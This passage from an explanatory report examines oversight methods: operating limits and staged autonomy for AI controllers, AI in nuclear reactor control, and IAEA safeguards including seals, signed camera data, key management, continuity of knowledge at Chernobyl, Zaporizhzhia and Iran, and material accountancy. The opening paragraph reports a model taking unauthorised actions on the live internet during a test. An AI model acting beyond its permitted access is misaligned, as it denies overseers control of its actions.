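Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. An overseer can test isolation, for example by trying to reach an outside address from inside the environment before each run, and by recording traffic at a boundary that neither the model nor the test's builder controls. But knowing whether the environment is connected is not enough. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after the testers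 had deliberately given it access.

### Too tight or too loose

A common objection to operating envelopes is that they will always be either too tight or too loose. Tight limits prevent useful work, as Google accepted when it gave up some energy savings. Looser limits let through cases that nobody considered. Remote Agent's planner, for example, was tested on the assumption that the probe would take at most 20 minutes to turn, but some turns could take more than an hour.

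More testing is of limited help because problems often come from combinations of values. One of the planner's problems arose only when three different times had particular values, but the automatic tests covered only combinations of two. If each of three settings can take ten values, a hundred well-chosen tests can cover every pair of values but only 100 of the 1,000 possible triples.

The objection that designers cannot anticipate everything a machine will do is weaker where the limits apply to results. Google's AI for cooling data centers surprised its operators by learning to produce colder water than normal in winter, which saved energy. Nobody had to anticipate this, because the limits applied to it like any other action. This approach works when the harm shows up in something a sensor can measure, such as temperature. Writing a numerical limit that separates harmless emails from damaging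 ones is much harder.

Another approach is staged autonomy, which means starting with tight limits and loosening them with experience. Google did this when it moved from recommendations to direct control within a narrow range, which it planned to widen later. *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), a report by Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), recommends something similar for AI in nuclear facilities. Operators who are unsure how reliable a system is should start with stricter controls and remove those that experience shows are unnecessary. They may need to design the facility from the outset so that they can change the controls later.

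Staged autonomy makes the drawbacks of tight limits temporary, but it only partly addresses the worry about unforeseen cases. A year of good behaviour in a narrow range is weak evidence about behaviour in a wider one, and some of that evidence stops applying if the developer retrains the model. The stages also take time, and people under pressure may skip one, as the Remote Agent team skipped its 12-hour trial.

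### AI at the controls of a reactor

Nuclear regulators may soon have to judge such arguments for reactor control. *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* (Patel, September 2026) reported the first US experiment in which engineers adjusted a reactor's power remotely and automatically in real time. Automatic control does not have to involve AI, but a partnership between Microsoft and the US Department of Energy is using AI to automate reactor control, according to *Microsoft's $60 Million Genesis Mission Commitment Puts Nuclear AI at the Center* (Larson, 2026).

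*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a set of shared principles from the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC), sorts uses of AI by how independently the system acts and how much harm its failure could do. AI control and protection algorithms can rank high on both. People may not have time to check such a system's output before it takes effect, so either the AI has to work properly or something more reliable has to contain its failures.

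Nuclear regulators know of no method for calculating how likely an AI component is to fail, and they think most AI systems are too complex for testing alone to give significant assurance. They suggest using conventional systems to limit what the AI can output. If every output within those limits is safe, the safety case can rest on the limits instead of on trust in the AI. Google's local controls for datacenter cooling worked on much the same principle, though a cooling failure in a datacenter is far less dangerous than a reactor accident.

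An AI with no direct control can still affect safety. The regulators give the example of a system that recommends less maintenance on a plant's turbine. The turbine might then shut down unexpectedly more often, which would shut down the reactor and put extra demands on its safety systems. A limit on the AI's outputs might not prevent this, because each recommendation might look reasonable by itself.

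The principles are not requirements or formal guidance. In 2024 the NRC, the American regulator, reviewed its regulations and more than 500 guides and found them generally sufficient to accommodate AI, though some areas might need clarification. This finding is about whether the rules can cover AI, not whether a particular AI could meet them.

In April 2026 ONR reported that research had still not found suitable ways to assure the safety of AI where its failure would have significant consequences. It was more hopeful about AI combined with conventional technology, and saw signs that good system design might make an adequate safety case possible in some applications, but there were few working examples. ONR studied two uses with industry, inspecting X-ray images of welds and sorting radioactive waste. Both give people more time to catch a mistake than they would have with an AI controlling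 a reactor.

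## Seals, signed data and continuity of knowledge in nuclear safeguards

An outside overseer also needs to find out whether a machine and its owner kept to the agreed limits. This is hard for the IAEA because its instruments are in buildings owned by the states it is checking. The operator supplies the electricity and lighting, and the data often leave over the operator's network. Agency staff may be absent for months at a time.

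A camera may overlook a pool of used reactor fuel, for example. The operator has declared that no fuel left the pool in March, and an analyst in Vienna has the March pictures. The agency can count the pictures as independent evidence only after ruling out that someone opened the camera, altered its pictures in transit or resent old ones.

### From the pool to Vienna

The camera sits in a tamper-indicating enclosure, a housing that shows a lasting mark if anyone opens or pierces it, though it does not have to keep intruders out. *Final Report for FY15 Spent Fuel Project Task 12* (Baldwin, 2016) sets out the requirements for instruments that would check used fuel before burial. The housing's surface must be continuous and open to inspection on every side, including the side that touches the floor, with no stickers that could cover a drilled hole. Every cable that enters the housing is a weak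 point. An intruder might even change how the instrument behaves by interrupting the current in the power cable. Some housings have a switch under the lid that raises an immediate alarm, but intruders can often bypass such switches.

Pointing a second camera at the first is a poor substitute for a tamper-indicating housing. A hole drilled in the housing is still there months later, but video shows the drilling only if that surface was in view and lit at the time. Baldwin knew of no unattended instrument that the IAEA had approved with camera surveillance in place of such a housing.

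Inspectors close the housing with a seal that anyone with cutters can break but nobody should be able to replace unnoticed. Passive seals have no electronics, carry individual markings and can be used only once. In *Containment and Surveillance*, Richter traces the IAEA's standard metal seal to one it borrowed from the US tax authority in 1966. Active seals monitor a loop, often an optical fibre, and log every opening and closing. Either kind can be intact even if the container has a hole in the back, so the agency's safeguards glossary requires inspectors to examine the seal, its attachment and the container.

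The electronics inside the housing sign each picture. They compute a hash, a short number that changes unpredictably if even one bit of the picture changes, and combine it with a secret number called the private key to make a signature. A program in Vienna computes the hash again from the picture it received and tests the signature with a matching public key. A forger can alter the picture and compute its new hash, but cannot sign that hash without the private key. Each message also needs a counter or a time stamp. Otherwise an operator could record one day's pictures, with their valid signatures, and send them again a month later.

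Data are unprotected until the instrument signs them, so any cable between the sensor and the signing electronics needs a tamper-indicating pipe. *The Impact of Safeguards Authentication Measures on the Facility Operator* (Tolk, Merkle and Aparo, 2008) describes a plant whose builders had laid long cables without one. Adding it later took several hundred metres of pipe and sealed junction boxes, all of which inspectors then had to examine. Signing the data closer to the sensor would have avoided much of this work. Once the data are signed, their route hardly matters. In at least one installation, they travel over the host country's network and are stored on its computers.

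A signed picture is still readable, so the instrument usually encrypts it as well. Encryption protects the operator's secrets from outsiders. It can also keep the agency's readings from the operator, who might otherwise adjust a declaration to match them.

The instrument also sends the agency regular state-of-health messages, which report whether it is working and whether it has detected tampering. A missing message is informative too, as with the weekly tones from New Horizons. If the instrument detects an intruder, it can erase its private key so that nobody can use the key to sign anything.

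The instrument keeps its data in its own memory. Richter points out that if the sensor unit has reliable power and storage, the computers and communication lines beyond it can be ordinary commercial products, because no data is lost if they break down temporarily.

Analysts in Vienna compare the pictures with what the operator declared, which is tedious work. Recording only when the scene changes can cut the number of pictures by a factor of up to 20. The agency has also begun to use deep learning, in which software learns from examples to recognise objects such as fuel containers. By mid-2025 it had authorised this at seven facilities in Canada and validated it for one in Japan, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). The software saves inspectors a lot of time, but they will presumably look less closely at the pictures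 it doesn't flag, so missing a container is a more serious error than raising a false alarm.

### Who holds the keys

A signature is of little use if someone else has the private key or if the International Atomic Energy Agency has the wrong public key. *Key Management Strategies for Safeguards Authentication and Encryption*, by Coram, Hymel and colleagues, describes how engineers at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States dealt with these problems over four generations of an electronic seal.

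The first generation used the same secret key at both ends, and staff loaded it by hand. Anyone who stole a copy could forge messages. The engineers accepted this risk because the method needs little computing power, so a battery can last for years, and because it can run on simple chips, which are easier to inspect for hidden functions.

Each second-generation seal made its own pair of keys, including a private key that never left the device. But it sent the public key to Vienna over the operator's network. An operator could intercept that first message, substitute its own public key, and then alter and re-sign everything the seal sent. The signatures would still pass the test in Vienna. The seal's encryption made this attack much harder, but staff still loaded the encryption key by hand, so someone might steal it.

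The third generation closed this gap with a signing authority, a device that the agency controls. Before the seal goes into the field, staff connect the two in a secure place, and the authority signs the seal's public key. An operator who substitutes another key cannot produce the authority's signature for it. The fourth generation also lets the seal and the agency's Vienna headquarters negotiate new encryption keys at any time, so a thief who extracts the seal's permanent key still can't read old messages. The whole scheme still depends on the agency having had secure custody of the device at the start.

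Trust in signed data also depends on the housing that protects the private key. Baldwin argues that if inspectors find a breach, they must stop trusting all data since the last clean inspection, however good the signatures, because the intruder may have copied the key. If they find a housing intact on 1 January and discover a hole in it on 1 April, they lose three months of evidence, even if someone drilled the hole on 31 March.

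The housing does not protect against a fault that was already inside when it was closed. Baldwin's example is Volkswagen, whose cars carried software that behaved differently during emissions tests. The agency therefore has to control how its instruments are designed, built and delivered, and have independent specialists check them for hidden functions.

### Equipment that the operator also uses

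Operators often want the same measurements as inspectors, and buying one instrument is cheaper than buying two. The IAEA allows joint use, but on conditions that operators may find irritating. Tolk and colleagues explain that once the agency has checked and sealed the instrument, the operator may not touch it without an inspector present. Agency staff have to maintain the parts that matter for security, so the plant may have to wait for repairs if the instrument breaks down outside working hours.

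The agency can also withhold some of the data from the operator until it has received the operator's declaration. If the operator sees a detector reading of 48 kilograms before declaring 48 kilograms, the declaration is no longer evidence of honest bookkeeping. An operator who needs the readings at once to run the plant is probably better off with a separate instrument.

State authorities also provide cameras for joint use and help develop the software that reviews the data, according to the IAEA. This saves the agency money, but some of the equipment then comes from the parties under inspection, so the agency's own checks matter more.

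Good authentication also benefits honest operators. If the data are unprotected, an error or a third party's interference can make it look as if the operator is hiding something, and the operator has no good way to prove otherwise.

### Two barriers instead of one

Used fuel is often stored in thick steel or concrete casks that the operator does not intend to reopen. Inspectors cannot easily measure what is inside, so they rely on containment and surveillance, the seals, barriers and cameras that show whether anything has moved since the last measurement. Where measuring again would be difficult, the agency normally applies two such measures together, such as a seal on each cask lid and a camera over the hall. In the year to June 2025, it approved a dual system for a dry store in Brazil.

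As with duplicate sensors, the second measure adds little if it can fail for the same reason as the first, such as a power cut that disables two cameras. The benefit is hard to quantify because, as Richter notes, nobody can calculate a detection probability for facilities where inspectors make no quantitative measurements.

Laser curtains are a newer option. A scanner monitors the boundary of a storage area and detects anything that crosses it, so inspectors do not have to seal every cask. By the end of 2024 the IAEA had them at five facilities in four states. However, a failed curtain could put every cask in the hall in doubt, whereas a broken seal affects only one. The IAEA does not discuss this risk.

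A broken seal does not prove that anyone has taken anything, because someone may have knocked it off with a forklift or cut it in an emergency. The agency checks whether anything is missing by measuring the material, which is simple for fresh fuel on a rack but very hard for material in a sealed cask.

### What 99.9% availability means

The IAEA reports that its digital cameras, measuring instruments, unattended monitors and electronic seals exceeded 99.9% availability in the year to June 2025. It attributes this to duplicated parts and preventive maintenance. The agency had about 55,600 registered items of equipment in total, which had cost more than €259 million.

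It is also replacing older devices. Inspectors can check a new passive seal on the spot, whereas they had to send the old metal one back to headquarters. A new active seal was in use at eight facilities in four states.

Availability here means one minus system failures divided by system uses, so five failures in 10,000 uses would give 99.95%. This is a good measure of whether the equipment works, which remote oversight depends on. But a camera that faced a blank wall all year would have perfect availability if it never broke down. A successful forgery would not lower availability either, because nobody would have recorded a failure. A camera that a state has removed is no longer in use, so it presumably drops out of the calculation.

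Testing how well equipment resists deception requires someone to try to deceive it. Before the agency authorises an instrument, it requires a vulnerability review by its own experts or an assessment by outsiders. The assumed attacker is the facility's operator, supported by the host state, with plenty of money, knowledge of the design and access to the device at any time. The specialists usually keep their findings secret, sometimes even from the instrument's developers. This is sensible, but it means the public has a figure for the equipment's reliability but not for its security.

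### A genuine picture of the wrong thing

If the housing is intact, the signature is valid and the counter has not skipped a number, the analyst knows that this camera took this picture and that nobody has changed it since. But the operator may have moved the camera a few degrees or hung a photograph of the pool in front of the lens, or a crane may have blocked the view while workers lifted fuel out behind it.

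Authentication proves where data came from and that they are unaltered, but it proves nothing about the scene being measured. Baldwin warns that signed data can be "bit-for-bit correct" yet "utterly untrue". His main example is a detector that measures fuel by exposing it to a neutron source of known strength. If someone swaps the source for a weaker one, the detector will still measure accurately and sign the result, but the conclusion about the fuel will be wrong.

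The remedy is to list every assumption behind the measurement and check each one separately. For the fuel detector, these include which assembly is in front of it, whether the assembly is fully inserted and what is in the water. Any signal that starts or stops the measurement may also need a signature. Some design choices can shorten the list. An instrument that surrounds the fuel on four sides is harder to trick than one that stands beside it, and a built-in test source makes it possible to check on command that the instrument still responds.

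A camera needs similar care. Inspectors can fix its mount with a seal and compare each view with a reference picture. A second sensor that works on a different principle, such as a radiation detector at the door, makes it much harder to stage a false scene because the operator has to fool both at once. No list of precautions is certain to be complete, so Baldwin wants outside specialists to attack the whole arrangement, not just the instrument.

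### Continuity of knowledge

All this equipment is meant to keep an inspection's findings usable for longer. Suppose an inspector measures the fuel in 100 casks on 1 March and seals them. On 1 September the seals are intact, and the camera's unbroken record shows that no cask has moved. The agency can still rely on the March measurements without opening a cask. This is called continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record that lets an overseer keep relying on an earlier verification.

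If the record has a gap in June, the agency no longer knows whether measurements made in March still hold in September. It can measure again if the material is within reach, but otherwise the record is nearly all it has. Finland is building an underground repository for used fuel, and inspectors won't be able to go back to canisters buried there. The agency is therefore developing a system that would match the instruments' data with the operator's declarations almost immediately and notify the operator when it is acceptable to take an irreversible step, such as welding a canister shut.

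Wars and political disputes have since tested continuity of knowledge in ways that engineers can't fully prepare for.

### Chernobyl and Zaporizhzhia, 2022

Russian forces occupied the Chernobyl site in Ukraine on 24 February 2022. In early March the IAEA's monitoring systems there stopped sending data to Vienna. The site lost its outside power supply for several days that month. Russian troops left at the end of March, and IAEA staff arrived in April.

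Data began to reach Vienna again after a break of about two months. The instruments had kept recording, and the agency recovered the stored data. A camera that takes a picture every ten minutes would store about 8,800 pictures in two months without a link. If the pictures are numbered and signed, and inspectors find the housing intact, an analyst can establish that none is missing and that nobody altered them during the occupation.

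So the agency kept its record, but if someone had removed fuel in the second week of March, the agency might not have found out until May. That delay is tolerable for used fuel, which takes months of processing to turn into a weapon, but would be far more worrying for material that is almost ready for use in one.

Russian forces seized Zaporizhzhia, Europe's largest nuclear power plant, in early March 2022. Transmission of safeguards data to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) stopped that month, again at the end of May and again in late June, and the agency restored it each time. While a link is down, nobody in Vienna can tell whether a shell has cut the cable or someone has switched the system off to hide something. The agency can use the stored data to settle the question afterwards.

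The evidence from Zaporizhzhia was weaker for a time because no International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) team reached the plant until September 2022. Remote checks can confirm signatures and read electronic seals, but an inspector has to be on site to check equipment housings for holes. The IAEA kept asking for access for this reason, and because it has to count and measure the nuclear material periodically.

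In 2025, the IAEA said its remote systems had played a vital role in maintaining continuity of knowledge where inspectors had limited access, particularly in Ukraine. The agency was assessing its own equipment, but the recovered data from 2022 support its assessment. A central store for used fuel on the Chernobyl site now relies on unattended instruments that transmit data remotely.

### Iran, 2021 to November 2026

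Iran's case involves several losses that began at different times, and news reports often run them together.

The first concerned the extra monitoring Iran had accepted under its 2015 nuclear deal with world powers. Iran stopped applying it in February 2021, describing this as a response to the American withdrawal from the deal and to sanctions. The IAEA's cameras continued recording for a while, but Iran held the recordings. In September 2021 Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, told its board that his confidence in maintaining continuity of knowledge had declined significantly because Iran was not answering requests for access to the equipment (Crisis Group quotes the statement).

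The surveillance record already had a gap that could not be repaired. An attack in June 2021 had damaged a workshop at Karaj that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and the memory of a destroyed camera went missing. In November, according to The Jerusalem Post, Grossi said that lack of access to Karaj was preventing the agency from restoring surveillance of everything the deal covered. In June 2022, during a dispute over a board resolution criticizing Iran, Iran removed 27 of the agency's cameras. After that, there were no recordings to hand over, and the agency could not establish how many centrifuges Iran had built.

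Inspectors could still visit the enrichment plants and measure the uranium until Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025 and the United States joined in. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, and that Iran has not said what happened to its highly enriched uranium. The IAEA's last figure was 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60%, which would need little further enrichment to reach the 90% used in weapons. The agency's guidelines call for checking such material every month.

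On 19 November 2025 Grossi told the board that inspectors were back in Iran and had visited many of the facilities that the attacks had not affected (IAEA, 2025). The next day the board adopted a resolution on Iran, and Iran then declared an end to a September agreement on resuming inspections of the bombed sites (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). The agency stopped all on-the-ground verification in Iran in February 2026, Grossi told the board that June (IAEA, 2026). A new war began on 28 February, and nuclear facilities were among the places hit (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*).

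Inspectors returned to one site, the Russian-fuelled power plant at Bushehr, on 12–15 September 2026. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) called it the only Iranian facility inspected "since last June". Given what Grossi had told the board the previous November, that can be right only if it means June 2026. On 19 November 2026 he reported that Bushehr was the only site inspected in the last quarter. The same day, the United States, Britain, France and Germany said that the agency had lost continuity of knowledge of the highly enriched uranium "for a year and a half", which slightly rounds up the 17 months since the strikes of June 2025.

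| What the IAEA lost | Since | Length by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A full record of centrifuge production | February 2021 | 5 years 9 months |
| Knowledge of the enriched uranium stock | June 2025 | 17 months |
| Inspections of undamaged sites, apart from Bushehr | February 2026 | 9 months |

Iran says it can't discuss inspections while it is under threat of attack. In a letter described by Associated Press, it cited the US president's public threats against its nuclear facilities. It also objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme, and said the agency must keep what it learns confidential. In September it called routine inspections under these conditions "materially impracticable", according to *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026) from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV. In November its ambassador,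 Reza Najafi, said blaming Iran for the disruption reversed cause and effect (Press TV, 2026). Iran says it will resume full safeguards when conditions allow. The four Western governments reply, citing Grossi, that there is no technical reason to keep inspectors out.

Iran's fear of attack is plainly real, since its sites have been bombed twice, but it could also be a convenient reason to hide the uranium. In either case, the agency's record has the same gap, and the agency cannot use Iran's explanation to fill it.

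### Why a lost record is harder to repair

At Chernobyl, the data existed throughout, but transmission failed. A technician could restore it with a new antenna, and because the data were signed, they were still useful after two months in occupied territory. When Iran removed the cameras, they stopped recording. Reinstalling them starts a new record but leaves a gap for the months in between.

The agency's other option is to measure everything again and start afresh. In principle, this can work for the uranium if Iran shows inspectors all of it, but they would have little to compare their measurements with. According to All Israel News, the agency said in June 2026 that it could not provide any information on the current size, composition or whereabouts of the enriched stock. Some of it may be under rubble, and some may have leaked or burned.

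Even a small shortfall would matter. The IAEA uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as the approximate amount from which someone could make a bomb. At 60% enrichment, 440.9 kilograms of uranium contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for ten bombs. If inspectors recovered nine-tenths of the stock, the missing tenth would still contain about 26 kilograms, enough for one. Because the cameras were not running, inspectors would have to decide without footage whether the bombing had scattered the missing uranium or someone had taken it.

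Centrifuges are a worse problem, because the agency does not know how many there should be. Inspectors could count 5,000 machines in declared halls and still not know whether another 500 were elsewhere. Iran's own production records might help, but the agency would have to check them without the recordings meant for that purpose.

The agency had no earlier knowledge of one site to maintain. Iran told it about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan in June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit on the day the strikes began. Seventeen months later, according to the Associated Press, the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any nuclear material.

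## Checking declarations against independent measurements

Seals and cameras can only preserve what inspectors have already established, and at Isfahan the IAEA had established nothing. Inspectors first have to find out whether a state's declaration is true. They check that the declared figures add up and measure some of the material themselves.

This is hardest in plants that handle nuclear material as liquid or powder. Inspectors can count fuel assemblies in a pool, but a reprocessing plant chops up used fuel and dissolves it in acid to extract the plutonium, so it has to keep its accounts in kilograms. At least once a year it calculates a material balance:

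Material unaccounted for = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory

Suppose a plant begins the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,900 kg and finds 590 kg at the end. It should have 600 kg left, so 10 kg is unaccounted for.

All four figures come from the operator. If the operator had taken the 10 kg, it could declare a closing inventory of 600 kg and the balance would be zero. Understating the receipts or overstating the shipments would work just as well. In the American Physical Society's *Physics and Society* (1990), James Lovett, a former IAEA official, compared the inspector to a bank examiner. The plant has to produce a balance that accounts for everything, and the inspector has to confirm that nobody falsified the figures in it. Inspectors therefore measure some containers and samples themselves, choosing them at random so that the operator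 can't prepare.

### Why honest plants rarely get zero

Every measurement has some error, so a balance calculated from thousands of them will almost never be exactly zero, and a plant that reported zero every month would look suspicious. The balance can even be negative, which happens when the plant measures more plutonium than its records account for.

Some plutonium also ends up where it is hard to measure. In January 2003 Japan disclosed that its Tokai reprocessing plant had measured 206 kg less plutonium since 1977 than the fuel sent there was supposed to contain. A few months later Japan attributed 106 kg of this to liquid waste, 12 kg to the metal tubes that had held the fuel and 29 kg to radioactive decay, leaving 59 kg unexplained. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, doubts that anyone could know these amounts so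 precisely, and the fuel's original plutonium content was also an estimate.

At a fuel factory in the same town, plutonium powder stuck to the inside of the sealed cabinets where staff handled it. By 1994, about 69 kg was unaccounted for. The factory's detectors could measure the stuck powder only to within about 15%, or 10 kg, so even if all 69 kg seemed to be in the cabinets, the IAEA could not rule out that enough for a bomb was missing. The agency wanted the operator to cut the cabinets open. According to Lyman, the operator resisted until a Washington group, the Nuclear Control Institute, made the discrepancy public. The operator then spent $100 million on cleaning out and replacing equipment, and in November 1996 it announced that the unaccounted-for amount was below 10 kg.

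### How much could go missing

The measurement error determines how large a loss must be to be detectable. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year with an overall measurement error of 1%, the standard deviation of its annual balance (the typical size of the error) is 80 kg.

If nothing is missing, errors will push the balance above 132 kg, or 1.645 standard deviations, about one year in 20. An agency willing to accept false alarms 5% of the time would therefore set its alarm at 132 kg. A loss of 132 kg would trigger this alarm only half the time, because errors are as likely to lower the balance as to raise it. For a 95% chance of detection, the loss has to be another 1.645 standard deviations larger, for a total of about 3.3 standard deviations, or 263 kg.

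The IAEA's "significant quantity" of plutonium, roughly enough to make a bomb, is 8 kg. The plant could lose almost 33 times this amount before the annual balance reliably showed the loss.

| Plutonium missing | Chance that the annual balance raises an alarm |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| 8 kg | 6% |
| 80 kg | 26% |
| 132 kg | 50% |
| 263 kg | 95% |

An annual balance is therefore almost useless for detecting the loss of 8 kg, enough for a single bomb. To detect that loss with the same confidence, the plant would have to reduce its overall error to about 0.03%.

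Lyman suggests that the agency should tolerate more false alarms, as airports do. But even with a false alarm every other year, the smallest loss the agency could detect with 95% probability would still be 132 kg.

### Miller's critique and the replies

Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made a similar calculation in a 1990 paper for the Nuclear Control Institute. According to Lyman, Miller found that at Japan's Rokkasho plant, with a planned capacity of 800 tonnes of used fuel a year, the smallest loss an annual balance could reliably detect was 246 kg. He presumably assumed slightly less plutonium than in the example above. The IAEA's stated goal was to detect the loss of 8 kg within a month. Miller thought it reasonable to judge safeguards by that goal, which they failed to meet at large plants.

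The agency had a more lenient standard, the "accountancy verification goal", based on what plants could measure. For a large plant, this was about 250 kg. The agency dropped the goal from its criteria in 1991. Lyman points out that this could count as raising standards or as hiding an embarrassing number.

Lovett, who had coordinated the IAEA's research on reprocessing, had made much the same complaint in July 1990, shortly before Miller's paper came out. He said the agency's current safeguards for reprocessing plants were not effective, but he thought they could be, and that most of the remaining problems were political. He estimated better instruments could bring the error down to about 0.3%, which would reduce the smallest detectable loss to around 75 kg.

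Lovett expected a larger improvement from more frequent balances. A plant that processes 8,000 kg in 50 working weeks handles 160 kg a week. A 1% measurement error on that is 1.6 kg, so a sudden loss of little more than 5 kg would stand out. In practice, measuring the plutonium inside a running plant adds further errors. Lovett cites an estimate that frequent balances could detect a loss of 18 kg in one week or 24 kg over a year, even with the older 1% error. He thought the 8 kg goal should be achievable with an error of 0.3%.

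Slow theft is harder to detect. Someone who takes 160 grams a week will have 8 kg after 50 weeks, but each week's loss is only a tenth of the standard deviation. Adding up the weekly balances helps if the errors are random, because they partly cancel. Fifty random errors of 1.6 kg add up to about 11 kg. But if one badly calibrated instrument causes the same error every week, the errors don't cancel, as with the biased salinity sensors on Argo's floats, and they total 80 kg. Statistical tests can correct for a steady bias by comparing new balances with the plant's past record, but only if that record is honest. An operator could start stealing in the first week so that the losses looked normal.

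Frequent balances also raise a practical problem. Lyman says a full inventory of a large plant takes about a week, so nobody could shut the plant down for one every week. Frequent balances therefore have to use measurements from tanks while the plant is running, and he saw little progress on accuracy. In 2001, the IAEA still expected an error of 1% at reprocessing plants.

Process monitoring addresses part of this problem. Instruments record the level and density of the liquid in each tank. If one tank loses 500 litres, another should gain the same amount. An unexplained transfer is suspicious even if nobody knows how much plutonium it contained.

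Containment and surveillance make it harder to get the plutonium out of the building. Early in the process the solution is so dilute that 8 kg of plutonium would take up about 4,000 litres, all of it intensely radioactive. Near the end, 30 or 40 litres would hold the same amount, so cameras and seals matter most there. However, the shielding of a large plant has more than 1,000 openings for pipes and cables. Inspectors need to check the design during construction, because radiation will later keep them out of many areas.

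Together these measures are much stronger than an annual balance. A thief would have to evade the cameras, leave the tank readings looking normal and keep each week's loss small. But nobody can calculate a reliable probability of detection for the combined measures, so it is hard to say whether the system meets the 8 kg goal. Lyman found no report on Rokkasho's safeguards that claimed it would.

### The leak at Thorp

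An accident at the Thorp reprocessing plant in Britain gave some idea of how such a system performs. In 2001 the plant's owner, BNFL, and the European inspectorate, Euratom, described near-real-time accounting there as fully operational. A pipe feeding one of the tanks used for accounting later began to leak. By the time the public learned of it in May 2005, 83 cubic metres of liquid containing about 190 kg of plutonium, or 24 significant quantities, had escaped inside the building.

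The leak went unnoticed for about eight months. Several of the safety instruments that should have revealed it were not working properly. The plant's safeguards staff gave the first warning in March 2005, when they noticed an abnormal gap between the amount of material the shipped fuel was supposed to contain and the amount the plant had measured. It took another month to confirm the cause.

BNFL praised its safeguards staff but said the accounting system had never been meant to track material in near real time. Lyman concludes that the earlier claim was a bluff, and that Euratom, which had its own access to the plant's data, apparently did no better. The accounts did reveal a loss that other instruments had missed, but the loss was large and nobody was trying to hide it. A thief would presumably have taken less and falsified some readings.

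### Correct but incomplete

A declaration is correct if everything it states is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. A material balance mainly tests correctness, because the equation covers only material that enters the declared plant. If a state secretly buys uranium and processes it in an undeclared building, every declared plant can still have a perfect balance. Similarly, a company could account for all the computation in its declared datacenters while leaving another datacenter undeclared.

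Iraq's case shows how much a declaration can omit. Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and accepted IAEA inspections at its Tuwaitha research centre, where it declared two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. Inspectors visited these facilities twice a year. The facilities occupied not much more than a quarter of the site, and the agency had no hard information about the rest, according to the IAEA Bulletin (1992).

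After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found about thirty sites of nuclear work in Iraq, according to the Washington Institute. Iraq had declared only Tuwaitha. The highly enriched fuel for the declared reactors appeared to be intact when inspectors checked it. The International Atomic Energy Agency had been guarding that fuel with some success while Iraq worked on enriching uranium elsewhere. More accurate measurements at the declared reactors would not have revealed the enrichment work.

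In a letter to *The New York Review of Books*, Miller (1991) argued that ordinary safeguards needed some of the sweeping powers that the United Nations had given inspectors in defeated Iraq. Without them, other states could hide weapons programmes while remaining nominal members of the treaty. Inspectors would need ways to find undeclared material.

### What a cotton cloth can reveal

Environmental sampling came out of the Iraqi inspections. Bombing had wrecked one facility so badly that inspectors could not carry out their normal checks, so they wiped surviving objects with cotton cloths. Dixit (2016) reports in *Swipe check* that the cloths picked up uranium ranging from depleted to highly enriched, which revealed much of what had happened there before the bombing. The agency adopted the method as an inspection measure in 1996.

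Inspectors open a sealed kit at the site, put on clean gloves and wipe surfaces with cotton swipes 10 centimetres square. The laboratory can test a whole swipe, which gives its average composition, or analyse individual particles. Particle analysis is especially useful when an operator mixes legitimate and secret work. A few highly enriched particles would barely change the average on a swipe covered with ordinary uranium, but they are unmistakable when analysed separately.

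According to the IAEA, a particle can show how enriched the material is, whether it has been in a reactor, what process produced it and how old it is. If a plant has declared that it enriches uranium to no more than 5%, and inspectors find a particle enriched to 60%, the state has to explain that particle. The particle doesn't show how much of this material the plant made, or even that the plant made it, since it could have arrived on second-hand equipment.

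Cleaning rarely removes every trace. Dixit says the agency's machines can identify uranium and plutonium in amounts below a trillionth of a gram and analyse a particle one-hundredth the width of a hair. A particle of uranium oxide that size weighs about five trillionths of a gram, so one gram of dust could contain 200 billion of them. If cleaners removed all but one in a million, 200,000 would remain in cracks, ducts and corners, and the inspector needs only a few. The state could demolish the room or replace its surfaces, but the work would be visible and the state would have to explain it.

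Swipe samples are strong evidence when inspectors find something, but a clean swipe is much weaker because the inspectors may have wiped the wrong surface or visited the wrong building.

In 2016 the agency used 19 outside laboratories as well as its own to analyse samples. It removed the country and place from each sample's label so that analysts could not favour or incriminate a particular state, and it mixed in control samples to test the analysts' accuracy.

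### Looking at the whole state

Inspectors can take samples only where they are allowed to go. In May 1997 the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement under which a state provides more information and gives inspectors broader access. It covers the state's whole nuclear fuel cycle, including work such as making centrifuge parts, which involves no nuclear material and so does not appear in a material balance.

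By 30 June 2025, 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had a protocol in force, according to the IAEA. Whether a state has one affects what the agency can conclude. Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament initiative, reports that around the time of the COVID-19 pandemic, the agency concluded that all nuclear material in 72 countries remained in peaceful use. For 60 others with a protocol, it was still evaluating whether there was undeclared material. For 45 without one, its conclusion covered only declared material, leaving open whether the declarations were complete.

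The agency also evaluates the state as a whole, in what it calls a state-level approach. Its staff identify each way the state could obtain weapons material, such as taking it from a declared store, misusing a declared plant or building a secret one. They estimate how long each route would take. Two years or less counts as near term, two to five as medium term, and anything longer as long term. They give the most attention to quick routes and those involving the most sensitive material. They then set detection targets for the steps along each route and choose inspections to meet them.

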